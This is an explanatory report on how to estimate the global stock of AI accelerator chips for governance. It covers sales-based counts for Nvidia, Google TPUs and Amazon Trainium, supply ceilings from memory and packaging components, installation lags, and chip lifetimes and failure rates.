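# Measuring the World's Stock of AI Chips for Governance

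## What is counted, and the method used to count it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary central processing unit (CPU) executes only a few instructions at a time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. Cloud and AI companies usually install several chips in each server and run the servers in data centres.

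Nobody keeps a worldwide register of AI chips, so every available figure is an estimate based on sales, prices and assumptions about how long chips last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Companies have bought many chips since then.

People who draft rules for AI often focus on chips because the other ingredients are so hard to control. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, and the same is true of training data and most algorithms. A chip has to be made in a factory and housed in a building with a large power supply, and two organisations cannot both use its full capacity at once. Epoch AI, a research group, also estimates that only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of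 the world's AI computing capacity. Some rules already depend on a count. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 requires a demonstration that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. That would be hard to show without an estimate of world production.

### Which chips are in

The choice of which devices to count can affect an estimate more than any later refinement. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) reviewed their own inventory of the world's information technology from 1986 to 2007. General-purpose computers, which range from pocket calculators and phones to supercomputers, held 41% of computing capacity in 1986 and only 3% in 2007. The rest was in graphics processors and in small specialised chips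 inside appliances, modems and cars. Counting those chips as well would have multiplied a 2007 total for general-purpose computers by about thirty.

For governance, it is useful to count only chips that a company can gather by the thousand in a data centre to train or run large models. This narrower definition excludes four groups of chips.

- **Gaming GPUs.** Epoch AI excludes them, while noting that some AI practitioners use them. An estimator who worries about evasion should probably keep a separate line for them, since a buyer cut off from data-centre chips has a reason to try gaming cards.
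- **Chips in cars.** Self-driving systems run AI models, but nobody can easily pool the processors of vehicles scattered across a country.
- **Ordinary servers.** Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, put the number of servers in American data centres at 30.9 million in 2024. Only 4.2 million of them had accelerators, as Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculate.
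- **Unsold inventories.** A chip in the maker's warehouse is not yet anyone's computing capacity. It joins the count on delivery to a buyer.

Some products, such as Nvidia's L40, fall between the groups. The L40 is a lower-grade data-centre GPU with almost no published sales figures, and Epoch AI rounds its sales to zero. However, Nvidia's reported revenue still includes L40 sales, and Epoch AI derives chip numbers from that revenue, so those sales end up in the H100 count.

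A chip count also depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but he was counting each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as a GPU. By the usual method, which counts packages, the figure was three million. Server counts also depend on the definition used. Smith and colleagues treat Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which contains 72 GPUs, as 18 servers with four GPUs each, though others could fairly count it as one machine.

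### Sold, installed, in use

A company may buy a chip months before switching it on. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, whether or not they are online. Smith and colleagues define the installed base as servers that are switched on, but they also start from shipments and apply an average lifetime, so their total probably includes chips that are not yet running as well. The two definitions differ most when purchases are growing fast, because a large share of all chips ever sold is then recent enough to be still waiting for a building or a power connection.

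Actual use is lower still than installed capacity. Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6–9% of the installed capacity of their general-purpose computers over the two decades, even counting every hour someone spent at a nearly idle machine as use. AI servers are busier. Smith and colleagues assume that a server runs at 80% of its maximum when it trains models and, by 2030, at 20% when it answers users' requests. They made these assumptions for an electricity forecast and say that their data were limited.

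For most governance questions, counting installed chips is more useful than measuring how much they are used. Idle chips can be put to use quickly, so a treaty that limits what a country *could* do has to include them. A rule about what someone actually did, such as a particular training run, requires data on use.

### Location, owner, user

A chip can be counted under the country of its owner, its location or its user. Google, for instance, sells computing time on TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. One of its TPUs in Taiwan has an American owner and may have a customer in a third country. Statistics often fail to separate these categories. Smith and colleagues point out that their data supplier, the market-research firm IDC, uses its worldwide total for custom AI chips as its figure for the United States, and they found no data to correct it.

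A chip's owner and user can also differ within a single country. Amazon owns its Trainium chips, but *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the AI company Anthropic as by far their largest user. A count by owner would attribute none of them to Anthropic. Nvidia's cloud division mostly uses chips that Nvidia sold to others and then rented back, so Nvidia is the maker and user of those chips but not their owner.

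One party often owns an AI chip while another uses it. National accountants met the same problem long ago with leased aircraft and rented buildings. The United Nations draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for economic statistics, describes an asset as a store of value that benefits its "economic owner" through holding or using it. When a chip is rented out, the owner collects the rent and the user gets the computation, which is what most AI rules are about.

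### The perpetual inventory method

Statistical offices face the same difficulty with lorries, lathes and office computers, because nobody counts them all. Instead, they add up records of what businesses bought each year and subtract whatever has probably left service. This is called the perpetual inventory method, and the fullest guide to it is the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statistical offices. UNECE (2000), the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, expected it to remain the main method despite its known weaknesses, because it is inexpensive and fairly easy to apply. One weakness is that statisticians never look at the machines, so a wrong assumption about how long they last can go unnoticed for years.

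For a single type of chip the formula is

K(t) = Σ I(t−s) × S(s) × E(s), summed over every age s from zero upwards.

K(t) is the stock at the end of year t. I(t−s) is the number of chips added s years earlier, a group statisticians call a vintage. S(s) is the share of a vintage still in service at age s, and E(s) is the work a surviving chip of that age can do compared with a new one. K(t) is the sum of every year's additions, each multiplied by the share surviving and by the remaining efficiency.

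Because AI chips differ in performance, an estimator counting several types converts each model into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, before adding them up. The OECD's statisticians similarly convert money spent in 1995 and money spent in 2005 into the prices of one year before adding the two amounts.

A shortcut removes the need to keep every vintage apart. Suppose that retirement and wear together take away the same fraction d of the remaining capacity each year. A vintage of age s then counts for (1−d)^s of its original size, and the sum becomes I(t) + (1−d)I(t−1) + (1−d)²I(t−2) and so on. Everything after the first term is last year's stock multiplied by (1−d). Hence

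K(t) = (1−d)K(t−1) + I(t).

If there were 100 chips last year, a fraction d = 0.2 of them is lost, and 60 new chips are added, the stock is 80 + 60 = 140. The estimate requires only these three numbers, and any error in the starting stock is multiplied by (1−d) each year. The OECD notes that most empirical studies have used this geometric pattern, and that it fits a whole vintage better than it fits a single machine, because machines of the same vintage retire at different ages.

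The shortcut suits AI chips poorly, however. A common rule of thumb sets d at two divided by the average service life, which gives 0.4 for a life of five years. (The OECD adds that no broad evidence supports the value.) If additions double every year and each chip works at full speed for five years before its owner removes it, the full formula gives a stock of 1.94 times the latest year's additions. The shortcut gives 1.43, about a quarter less, because it removes 40% of last year's chips when practically all of them are still running. Faster growth makes the stock younger, so accuracy about the first years of a chip's life matters more.

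### Three stocks from ten chips

The method produces three totals, depending on what is used for E(s). The gross stock counts every surviving chip as if it were new. The productive stock weights each chip by the work it can still do. The net stock weights each chip by its remaining value, using the price of an old chip relative to a new one instead of efficiency.

In this example, an owner bought ten identical chips, four of them three years ago and six last year. One of the older four has failed. The efficiency and price figures are invented.

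| | Three years old | One year old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Still in service: **gross stock** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Work per chip, relative to new | 0.9 | 1.0 | |
| **Productive stock** | 2.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Price per chip, relative to new | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| **Net stock** | 0.9 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The right figure is 8.7 for someone who wants to know what the owner can compute, and 5.1 for a lender who wants to know what the chips would sell for. Older United Nations guidance makes a similar distinction, with net figures for balance sheets and gross figures for comparing capital with production. The 2025 SNA covers the two questions in separate chapters. The drafts in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024) include one on the balance sheet, which records wealth, and another on capital services, the flow of work that assets supply to production. Capital services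 were optional in the 2008 edition. In response to one comment, the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposes clarifying that the table on them is part of the integrated accounts.

A longer OECD example covers sixteen years of purchases of one type of asset with an average life of eight years. The purchases total about 16,150 currency units in constant prices. Measured on a single date, the same machines have a gross stock of 11,174, a productive stock of 5,502 and a net stock of 4,112.

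The wide gap between gross and productive stock in that example comes from assuming that each machine loses the same amount of efficiency every year until it has none left, and chips do not seem to behave like that. The OECD cites a study by Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, which found that resold personal computers lost value because better computers had appeared, and that the loss from age itself was negligible after allowing for this obsolescence. If the same holds for accelerators, a four-year-old chip sells for little but computes nearly as much as it did when new. The gross stock then approximates the productive stock fairly well, and the net stock badly understates capability. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because data-centre chips run hot around the clock and desktop computers do not. It still means that we cannot infer a company's computing power from the value of the equipment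 in its accounts.

### Earlier counts of computing equipment

Two research groups have made similar estimates for computers. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 technologies and estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, with capacity growing by 58% a year. Drawing on more than 1,100 sources, they multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the performance of one device and added up the results. Their 2012 article describes another method, which other researchers had applied to company servers, of multiplying the money spent by the performance that a dollar buys. They argue that neither method is better in principle and that the choice usually depends on which records exist. The same is true for AI chips, and most of the records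 available to estimators are about money.

The Berkeley researchers come closer to a textbook perpetual inventory. They buy shipment data from market analysts and apply an average lifetime to estimate the number of servers in place each year. Their 2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report, which Congress had requested, assumed one lifetime for all servers. The 2026 update uses a separate lifetime of five years for accelerated servers and tests 4 and 5.5 years as alternatives. Shortening the lifetime from five years to four, with the same purchases, reduces the number of AI servers in American data centres in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million. There is little evidence for choosing between the two. Some industry experts report lifetimes of one to three years in certain deployments, but other accelerated servers have run for more than five.

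### The order of work

An estimate of the AI chip stock starts with the number of chips of each model that makers delivered in each period. The estimator then subtracts retired chips and converts the rest into a common unit before adding them up, because a simple count treats a chip from 2020 and one from 2025 as equal. Dividing the total by country, owner and user comes afterwards, since makers' figures are mostly global and give little information about where the chips went. A company's disclosure or a data centre's electricity demand can then serve as a check, but only if the estimator has not already used it to build the estimate. Finally, the estimator compares the remaining error with the error a given rule can tolerate, because an error of 30% might make one rule unworkable and make no difference to another.

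## Counting new chips from sales, prices and components

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they deliver, but listed companies publish their revenue, and dividing revenue by the price of a chip gives a count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data applies this method to Nvidia in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Every quarter Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue in two parts, compute and networking. Epoch AI leaves out networking, which covers the cables and switches that join chips together. Compute revenue comes mostly from GPUs but includes some software and cloud rental (about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024), so Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware.

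The next step is to split sales by chip model. Nvidia doesn't publish this split consistently, but its executives disclose a good deal on earnings calls. They put sales of Blackwell, then the newest generation, at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025. China accounted for about 13% of revenue in 2024, which gives a rough share for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers under US export rules. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

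Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia has mostly stopped publishing them. Epoch AI uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip and year. For 2024 it uses $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 and $10,000–15,000 for an H20. For the Blackwell B200 it uses $33,000–42,000.

For example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025. If 97% of that was hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion, which is divided up here using the midpoint of each price range.

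| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million |

Epoch AI does this quarter by quarter and gets nearly the same totals. Its figures for calendar year 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s. The H100 and H200 total matches exactly, but this is partly chance, because the two estimates cover years that are offset by a month.

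Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses a range for each input instead of a single number. The program draws a random value from every range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90% is the interval. For the third quarter of 2024, the estimate is 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000. The top of that interval is 1.38 times the bottom. The price range alone would produce a ratio of 1.28, so most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the price. Estimates for other chips are less certain, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median.

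### Choices that move the Nvidia figure

Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. According to a parts estimate cited by Epoch AI, an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in such a server, dividing revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the count by about 38%. But Dell, Supermicro and others assemble most of the servers, and a 2023 article put sales of Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue. On those figures, the extra parts account for only 5–6% of data-centre revenue.

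The problem is bigger for Blackwell, because most customers buy it in racks of 72 GPUs. Analysts at HSBC put the price of a rack at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts it at up to $3.5 million. That is $36,000 per GPU or up to $49,000, and the same revenue implies about a third more chips at the lower price than at the higher one. Nvidia also counts part of a rack's price, perhaps as much as 18%, as networking revenue. Epoch AI allows for this in its range of $33,000–42,000 per GPU, but describes the width of that range as "somewhat unprincipled".

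Bulk discounts have the opposite effect. Public listings put H100 servers at around $35,000 per GPU, but SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* in September 2024 that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000–23,000. Using the listed price would reduce the count of H100s and H200s in the table above from 2.67 million to 2.15 million. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since given a better figure. He said Nvidia had sold four million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, although the sales and revenue figures both look rounded.

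The model's Hopper count is also now partly fitted to Huang's statement. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that staff discovered in January 2026 that their code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Correcting the bug produced an estimate of more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it started. This was a sensible repair, but it means that the count's agreement with Huang is weak evidence that the method works.

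Changing the assumed split of revenue between chip models can move the estimated number of chips and their total computing capacity in opposite directions. Suppose $1 billion of the revenue in the table came from H20s instead of H100s. The estimate would then include 82,000 more H20s and 35,000 fewer H100s, a net increase of 47,000 chips. But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing capacity, so total capacity would fall by the equivalent of 23,000 H100s.

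Mistakes of this kind are most likely when one generation replaces another, which can happen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32.0 billion on GB300 systems and $15.5 billion on GB200 systems, both from the Blackwell generation, and $0.6 billion on H100s and H200s, from the older Hopper generation. Sales of the older chips don't always fall steadily, though. Nvidia called the move to Blackwell "nearly complete" in spring 2025, but its Hopper sales rose the following quarter.

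Analysts also have to estimate a price for each new generation of chips before there is much evidence for one. Epoch AI tried estimating the B200's price from a production cost of about $6,400. A gross margin of 75–80% (the share of the price left after production costs) gives a price of $25,000–32,000, whereas Huang had spoken of $30,000–40,000. The same problem will soon arise with Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin but, according to Epoch AI, had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

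Fiscal calendars can also cause errors. Nvidia's fiscal year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar, so "fiscal 2025" is almost entirely 2024. Compute revenue rose from $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so putting these figures in the wrong calendar years would cause an error of more than a factor of two. Epoch AI also has to convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, which it does by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. Nvidia's first $11 billion of Blackwell revenue came between November 2024 and January 2025. The constant rate puts two-thirds of those chips, about 200,000, before the new year. Nvidia was still increasing production, so more than a third probably arrived in January.

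Estimating sales for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips on the open market, requires one more guess, because AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre division, which sells ordinary server processors as well as Instinct GPUs. For 2024, the estimate can rest on AMD's statement that Instinct revenue had passed $5 billion. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only put Instinct at 25–40% of the division's $3.24 billion in revenue. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, and converting revenue to chip counts adds more uncertainty because AMD's prices vary a lot by customer. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for an MI300X, at the bottom of a range that runs to $15,000.

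### Google's TPU: spending from one company, cost from another

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so its accounts show no TPU revenue. Google designs the overall architecture, and the chip company Broadcom does the detailed physical design, orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Google's purchases therefore appear as Broadcom's sales.

Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its fiscal year 2024. Its executives said that custom accelerators made up 65–70% of this, or $8–8.5 billion, and networking chips the rest. The two main customers for the accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, and subtracting this leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

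Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from the parts. It adds up the silicon that does the arithmetic, the memory, the packaging that joins the two, and smaller items such as the circuit board and final testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit using

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The table shows the results for four recent models. The last two columns come from dividing Epoch AI's capacity figures by its chip counts and prices.

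| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 0.19 |

Epoch AI estimates that roughly two-thirds of the TPUs Google bought in 2024 were v5e chips, a quarter v5p and a tenth v6e. With that mix, the average price was about $3,600, so $7.25 billion would buy about two million chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the calendar year is 2.2 million. Part of the difference is again that Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November.

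Broadcom's margin is the least reliable input. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall figure, then about 75%. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45–50%. Epoch AI uses 50–65%, a range that affects the count substantially because the formula divides by what is left after the margin. A v7 that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a margin of 50% and for $14,300 at 65%, so the choice changes the count by 43%. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

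The mix of models matters even more for capacity. Google's production tends to switch from one model to the next with little overlap, and Epoch AI dates each switch mostly from what industry experts tell it. In January 2026, after some of them said that new models had taken over faster than it had assumed, Epoch AI revised the mix and cut the margins slightly. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total capacity by 36%, according to its changelog. As the last column of the table shows, a dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times the capacity of a dollar spent on the v5e, so the revision could raise capacity this much with almost no change in Google's estimated spending.

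Isolating Google's share of Broadcom's AI chip revenue has become harder since 2024, when the estimator only had to subtract Meta. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments were growing for Google, Anthropic (which uses Google's TPU design), OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. In the same quarter, Broadcom began production shipments of another TPU, the 8i, and started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

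Google has also begun to sell complete TPU systems to outsiders, and SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's demand at a million TPUs or more. If Broadcom's revenue comes to include whole systems, the server premium will complicate the TPU model as it does the Nvidia model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates roughly 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of two million H100s, but this estimate relies on more guesses about customers than the one for 2024 did. An estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

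### Amazon's chips

Neither method works for Amazon's Trainium. Amazon designs the chip through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, keeps it for its own data centres, and rents out computing time on it. Marvell and Alchip help with the design, but the work reportedly earns them much less than the TPU earns Broadcom, and no large supplier's accounts would reveal Amazon's purchases.

The count therefore depends on what Amazon discloses. In its results of 5 February 2026, the company announced that "1.4 million chips" of the Trainium2 model had "landed". Epoch AI used this as its estimate for the end of 2025, replacing an earlier figure of 2.5 million that it had inferred from two data-centre campuses. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running. The announcement also came five weeks after the end of the year, and Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10% for this gap.

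A single total also doesn't show when the chips arrived. To spread the 1.4 million over eight quarters, Epoch AI uses a growth rate from a SemiAnalysis chart, and puts 300,000 in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. Amazon gave no number for the next model, Trainium3, and Epoch AI left it out of its February 2026 estimates. Almost as little is known about Amazon's older chips, which numbered between 200,000 and a million in 2024. Each has only about 30% of the computing power of a Trainium2, so even a million would make up no more than about a fifth of Amazon's total capacity.

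### Counting components

Another way to count new chips is to look at the factories that make their components. An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, which TSMC makes on 12-inch wafers. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the die and are made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The third is advanced packaging, which mounts the die and memory on a shared layer of fine wiring. Nearly every high-end AI chip uses TSMC's version, CoWoS.

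Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data estimates the world supply of each input separately.

- **Logic wafers.** TSMC reports its revenue by manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $10.08 billion from its 5-nanometre family, and at about $17,500 per wafer that is 576,000 wafers.
- **Packaging.** Industry reports give TSMC's monthly capacity at each year's end: 35,000–40,000 wafers for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025. Epoch AI draws a straight line between them.
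- **Memory.** Epoch AI takes one supplier's HBM revenue and divides it by that supplier's share of the market, then checks the year's total against published figures of about $35 billion for 2025.

To estimate how much silicon, packaging and memory chip designers used, Epoch AI multiplies its own sales figures by the amount of each in a chip. Its component data is therefore more a check on the sales model than an independent count. If the sales model overcounted by two million chips, for example, the memory those chips required would also have to fit within the available supply.

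An estimator can also use the supply of memory to set a ceiling on the number of chips made. A B300, Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell chip, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, which costs $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte, one of the prices that Epoch AI uses. At that price, the world's $35 billion of HBM in 2025 could have equipped at most 8.1 million B300s, whatever revenue companies reported. The four American designers in the data (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 90% of the memory. The remaining $3.5 billion was enough for around 800,000 B300s, which is a rough limit on what unlisted companies and secret programmes could have built that year from newly made memory.

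Some components set a tighter ceiling than others. The four designers took only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so the ceiling from wafer supply is very loose, at roughly ten times as many AI chips. Wafers are also hard to convert into chips, because anywhere from 50% to 85% of the dies on a wafer work, and an estimator who doesn't know the true yield can be wrong by 70%. Packaging was the scarce input at the end of 2024, when the four designers used 98% of it. Memory became the scarce input in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the shortage will last through 2027. Memory is therefore probably the best component to count for now.

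Component data is most useful for counting chips that have been made but not sold. When the United States blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value unsold goods at production cost, so Epoch AI used the H20's production cost to estimate that the write-off covered 600,000–700,000 chips, about two-thirds of a normal year's sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. A model based on revenue would miss all of these chips. Using sale prices to convert inventory values into chips would also undercount them. An H200 costs about $3,480 to make, so $1 billion of H200 inventory is about 287,000 chips, while $1 billion of H200 sales is about 35,000.

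Companies that publish no accounts still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their purchases are part of what remains after subtracting the four designers' share. This remainder rose to 36% of world HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of new US export controls, and fell to 15% in the next quarter. Chips also appear in factory data before they appear in sales data. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

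The remainder is uncertain, however, because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If the four designers used 5% less memory than Epoch AI calculates, their share falls from 90% to 85.5% and the remainder grows by almost half, from 10% to 14.5%. The remainder also mixes hidden demand with idle capacity, stocks at suppliers and error. Epoch AI trusts the yearly remainders more than the quarterly ones, because the quarterly figures change considerably with the assumed number of weeks between factory and sale.

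Outside estimates mostly agree with these figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers of packaging in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Their estimates for Google differ more, at 51,000 and 70,000, though JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's chips together.

### From sale to installation

All of these methods count chips when they are sold, which can be months before they are running. Nvidia often sells to a company that builds servers, and it may record the revenue before the final customer has received anything. The server maker then has to assemble and ship the machines, and the cloud company has to install, connect and test them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from new hardware. By the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. For its estimates of OpenAI's chips, Epoch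 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's recorded sale and the customer's first use.

Waiting for electricity can cause longer delays. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and an AI data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips draw. On those figures, the 791,000 H100s and H200s sold in the third quarter of 2024 needed about 1.1 gigawatts. That is nearly double the combined capacity of OpenAI's data centres at the end of that year, which was 0.6 gigawatts.

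Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of chips by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to come into use, only those sold by the end of September were operating at year-end, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the figure is 12 million.

The gap of 4 million H100e between chips sold and chips in operation follows from the rate of growth. If the cumulative number sold grows by a factor of g each year and chips start running L years after they are sold, the share in operation is g^(−L). The total roughly tripled in 2025, so g = 3. With a three-month delay (L = 0.25), the share is 0.76, or about 15 million out of 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

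| Growth in the total sold | Not yet running, one-quarter lag | Not yet running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times a year | 4% | 9% |
| 2.5 times a year | 20% | 37% |
| 3 times a year | 24% | 42% |

For AI chips, a three-month delay causes an error as large as many of the errors in price, though it could be ignored for stocks that grow slowly, such as lorries or lathes. Growth has slowed a little, and Epoch AI now finds that the capacity sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a one-quarter lag still leaves a fifth of all chips waiting. For comparison with the 4 million H100e, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025.

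No one has measured the average lag between sale and operation, and a single value for every maker is surely wrong. If Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" chips were already running, subtracting a quarter's worth of them would remove capacity that was in use. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and probably take longer to start running than TPUs, which Google installs in its own buildings. An estimator would do better to apply a separate lag to each maker and publish both the sold and operating totals. Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s should be listed separately, since they were in neither total at the end of 2025 and a single export licence could move them into the sold total.

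## How long chips stay in service and how they lose value

Owners seldom announce when they take AI chips out of service, so anyone estimating the stock has to assume a service life. People who disagree about the right figure often confuse failure, retirement, lost efficiency and lost value. A chip fails when it stops working for good. An owner retires a chip by taking it out of service, whether or not it still works. A chip loses efficiency if it does less work per hour than when new, and it loses value if it sells or rents for less.

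Nvidia's A100 has lost roughly two-thirds of its rental value, but many A100s are still in service and compute at least as fast as they did when new. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and six years later the going rate is $1.02–1.58, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* In the perpetual inventory formula, failure and retirement both reduce the share of chips that survive, while efficiency is a separate term. A chip's value affects only the net stock.

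### Survival curves

A survival curve gives the share of a vintage still in service at each age. The OECD treats service life as an economic concept rather than an engineering one because owners often retire a working machine when a better or cheaper one appears. It also distinguishes a vintage's average service life from its maximum, since identical machines leave service at different ages.

To draw the curve, a statistician chooses a mean life and a spread around it. The mean usually comes from tax schedules, company accounts, surveys of businesses or expert advice. For the spread, statistical offices pick a standard formula. A common one is the Weibull curve,

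S(s) = exp(−(s/λ)^k),

where λ sets how long the machines last and k sets how closely their retirements cluster. With k = 1, the same fraction of the survivors leaves every year. With k = 3, few leave early and most go within a couple of years of the mean. The table compares three curves that all have a mean life of five years.

| | All retired at exactly five years | Clustered around five years (k = 3) | Same fraction every year (k = 1) |
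|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving after 1 year | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| Surviving after 3 years | 100% | 86% | 55% |
| Surviving after 7 years | 0% | 14% | 25% |
| Share of all chips ever sold that has gone, if additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 1% | 3% | 18% |

If additions were the same every year, all three curves would give the same stock, equal to five years of additions. When additions grow fast, most chips are young, so the curves give very different stocks. An estimate of today's AI chip stock therefore depends much more on how many chips disappear in their first two or three years than on whether the survivors last five years or seven.

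### Failure

The most quoted failure figure comes from a log Meta published in 2024, covering 54 days of training for the language model Llama 3. The training run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned stoppages, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. Those 220 events correspond to an annual rate of about nine per hundred chips, and people often repeat this as a failure rate of 9%.

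Zeoli explains that Meta counted interruptions to training, so its figure is not the number of chips replaced. The chips in a large training run work in step, so an error in one stops the whole job. Most memory errors go away once the chip swaps the faulty row of memory cells for a spare and engineers restart the run. One bad chip can also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it.

Replacement records suggest a much lower rate. Staff at the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer replaced six cards among 448 A100s observed for 895 days and 608 H100s observed for 146 days. Zeoli's rates are 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100, which imply that four of the replaced cards were A100s and two were H100s. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year by the usual statistical test.

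Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an older chip, at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory error that the chip can detect but not correct. This figure leaves out other kinds of failure, but it is evidence against the idea that heavy use makes GPUs fail within a few years.

Newer chips may fail more often. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) raises the possibility that extreme heat increases GPU failure rates, and a Blackwell chip draws about three times as much power as a V100. The oldest Blackwells have been running for only about two years, so nobody can yet measure how long they last. Still, at 2.5-fold annual growth, even a failure rate of 3% a year would remove only about 3% of all chips ever sold, compared with the 9% that someone would estimate by misreading Meta's log.

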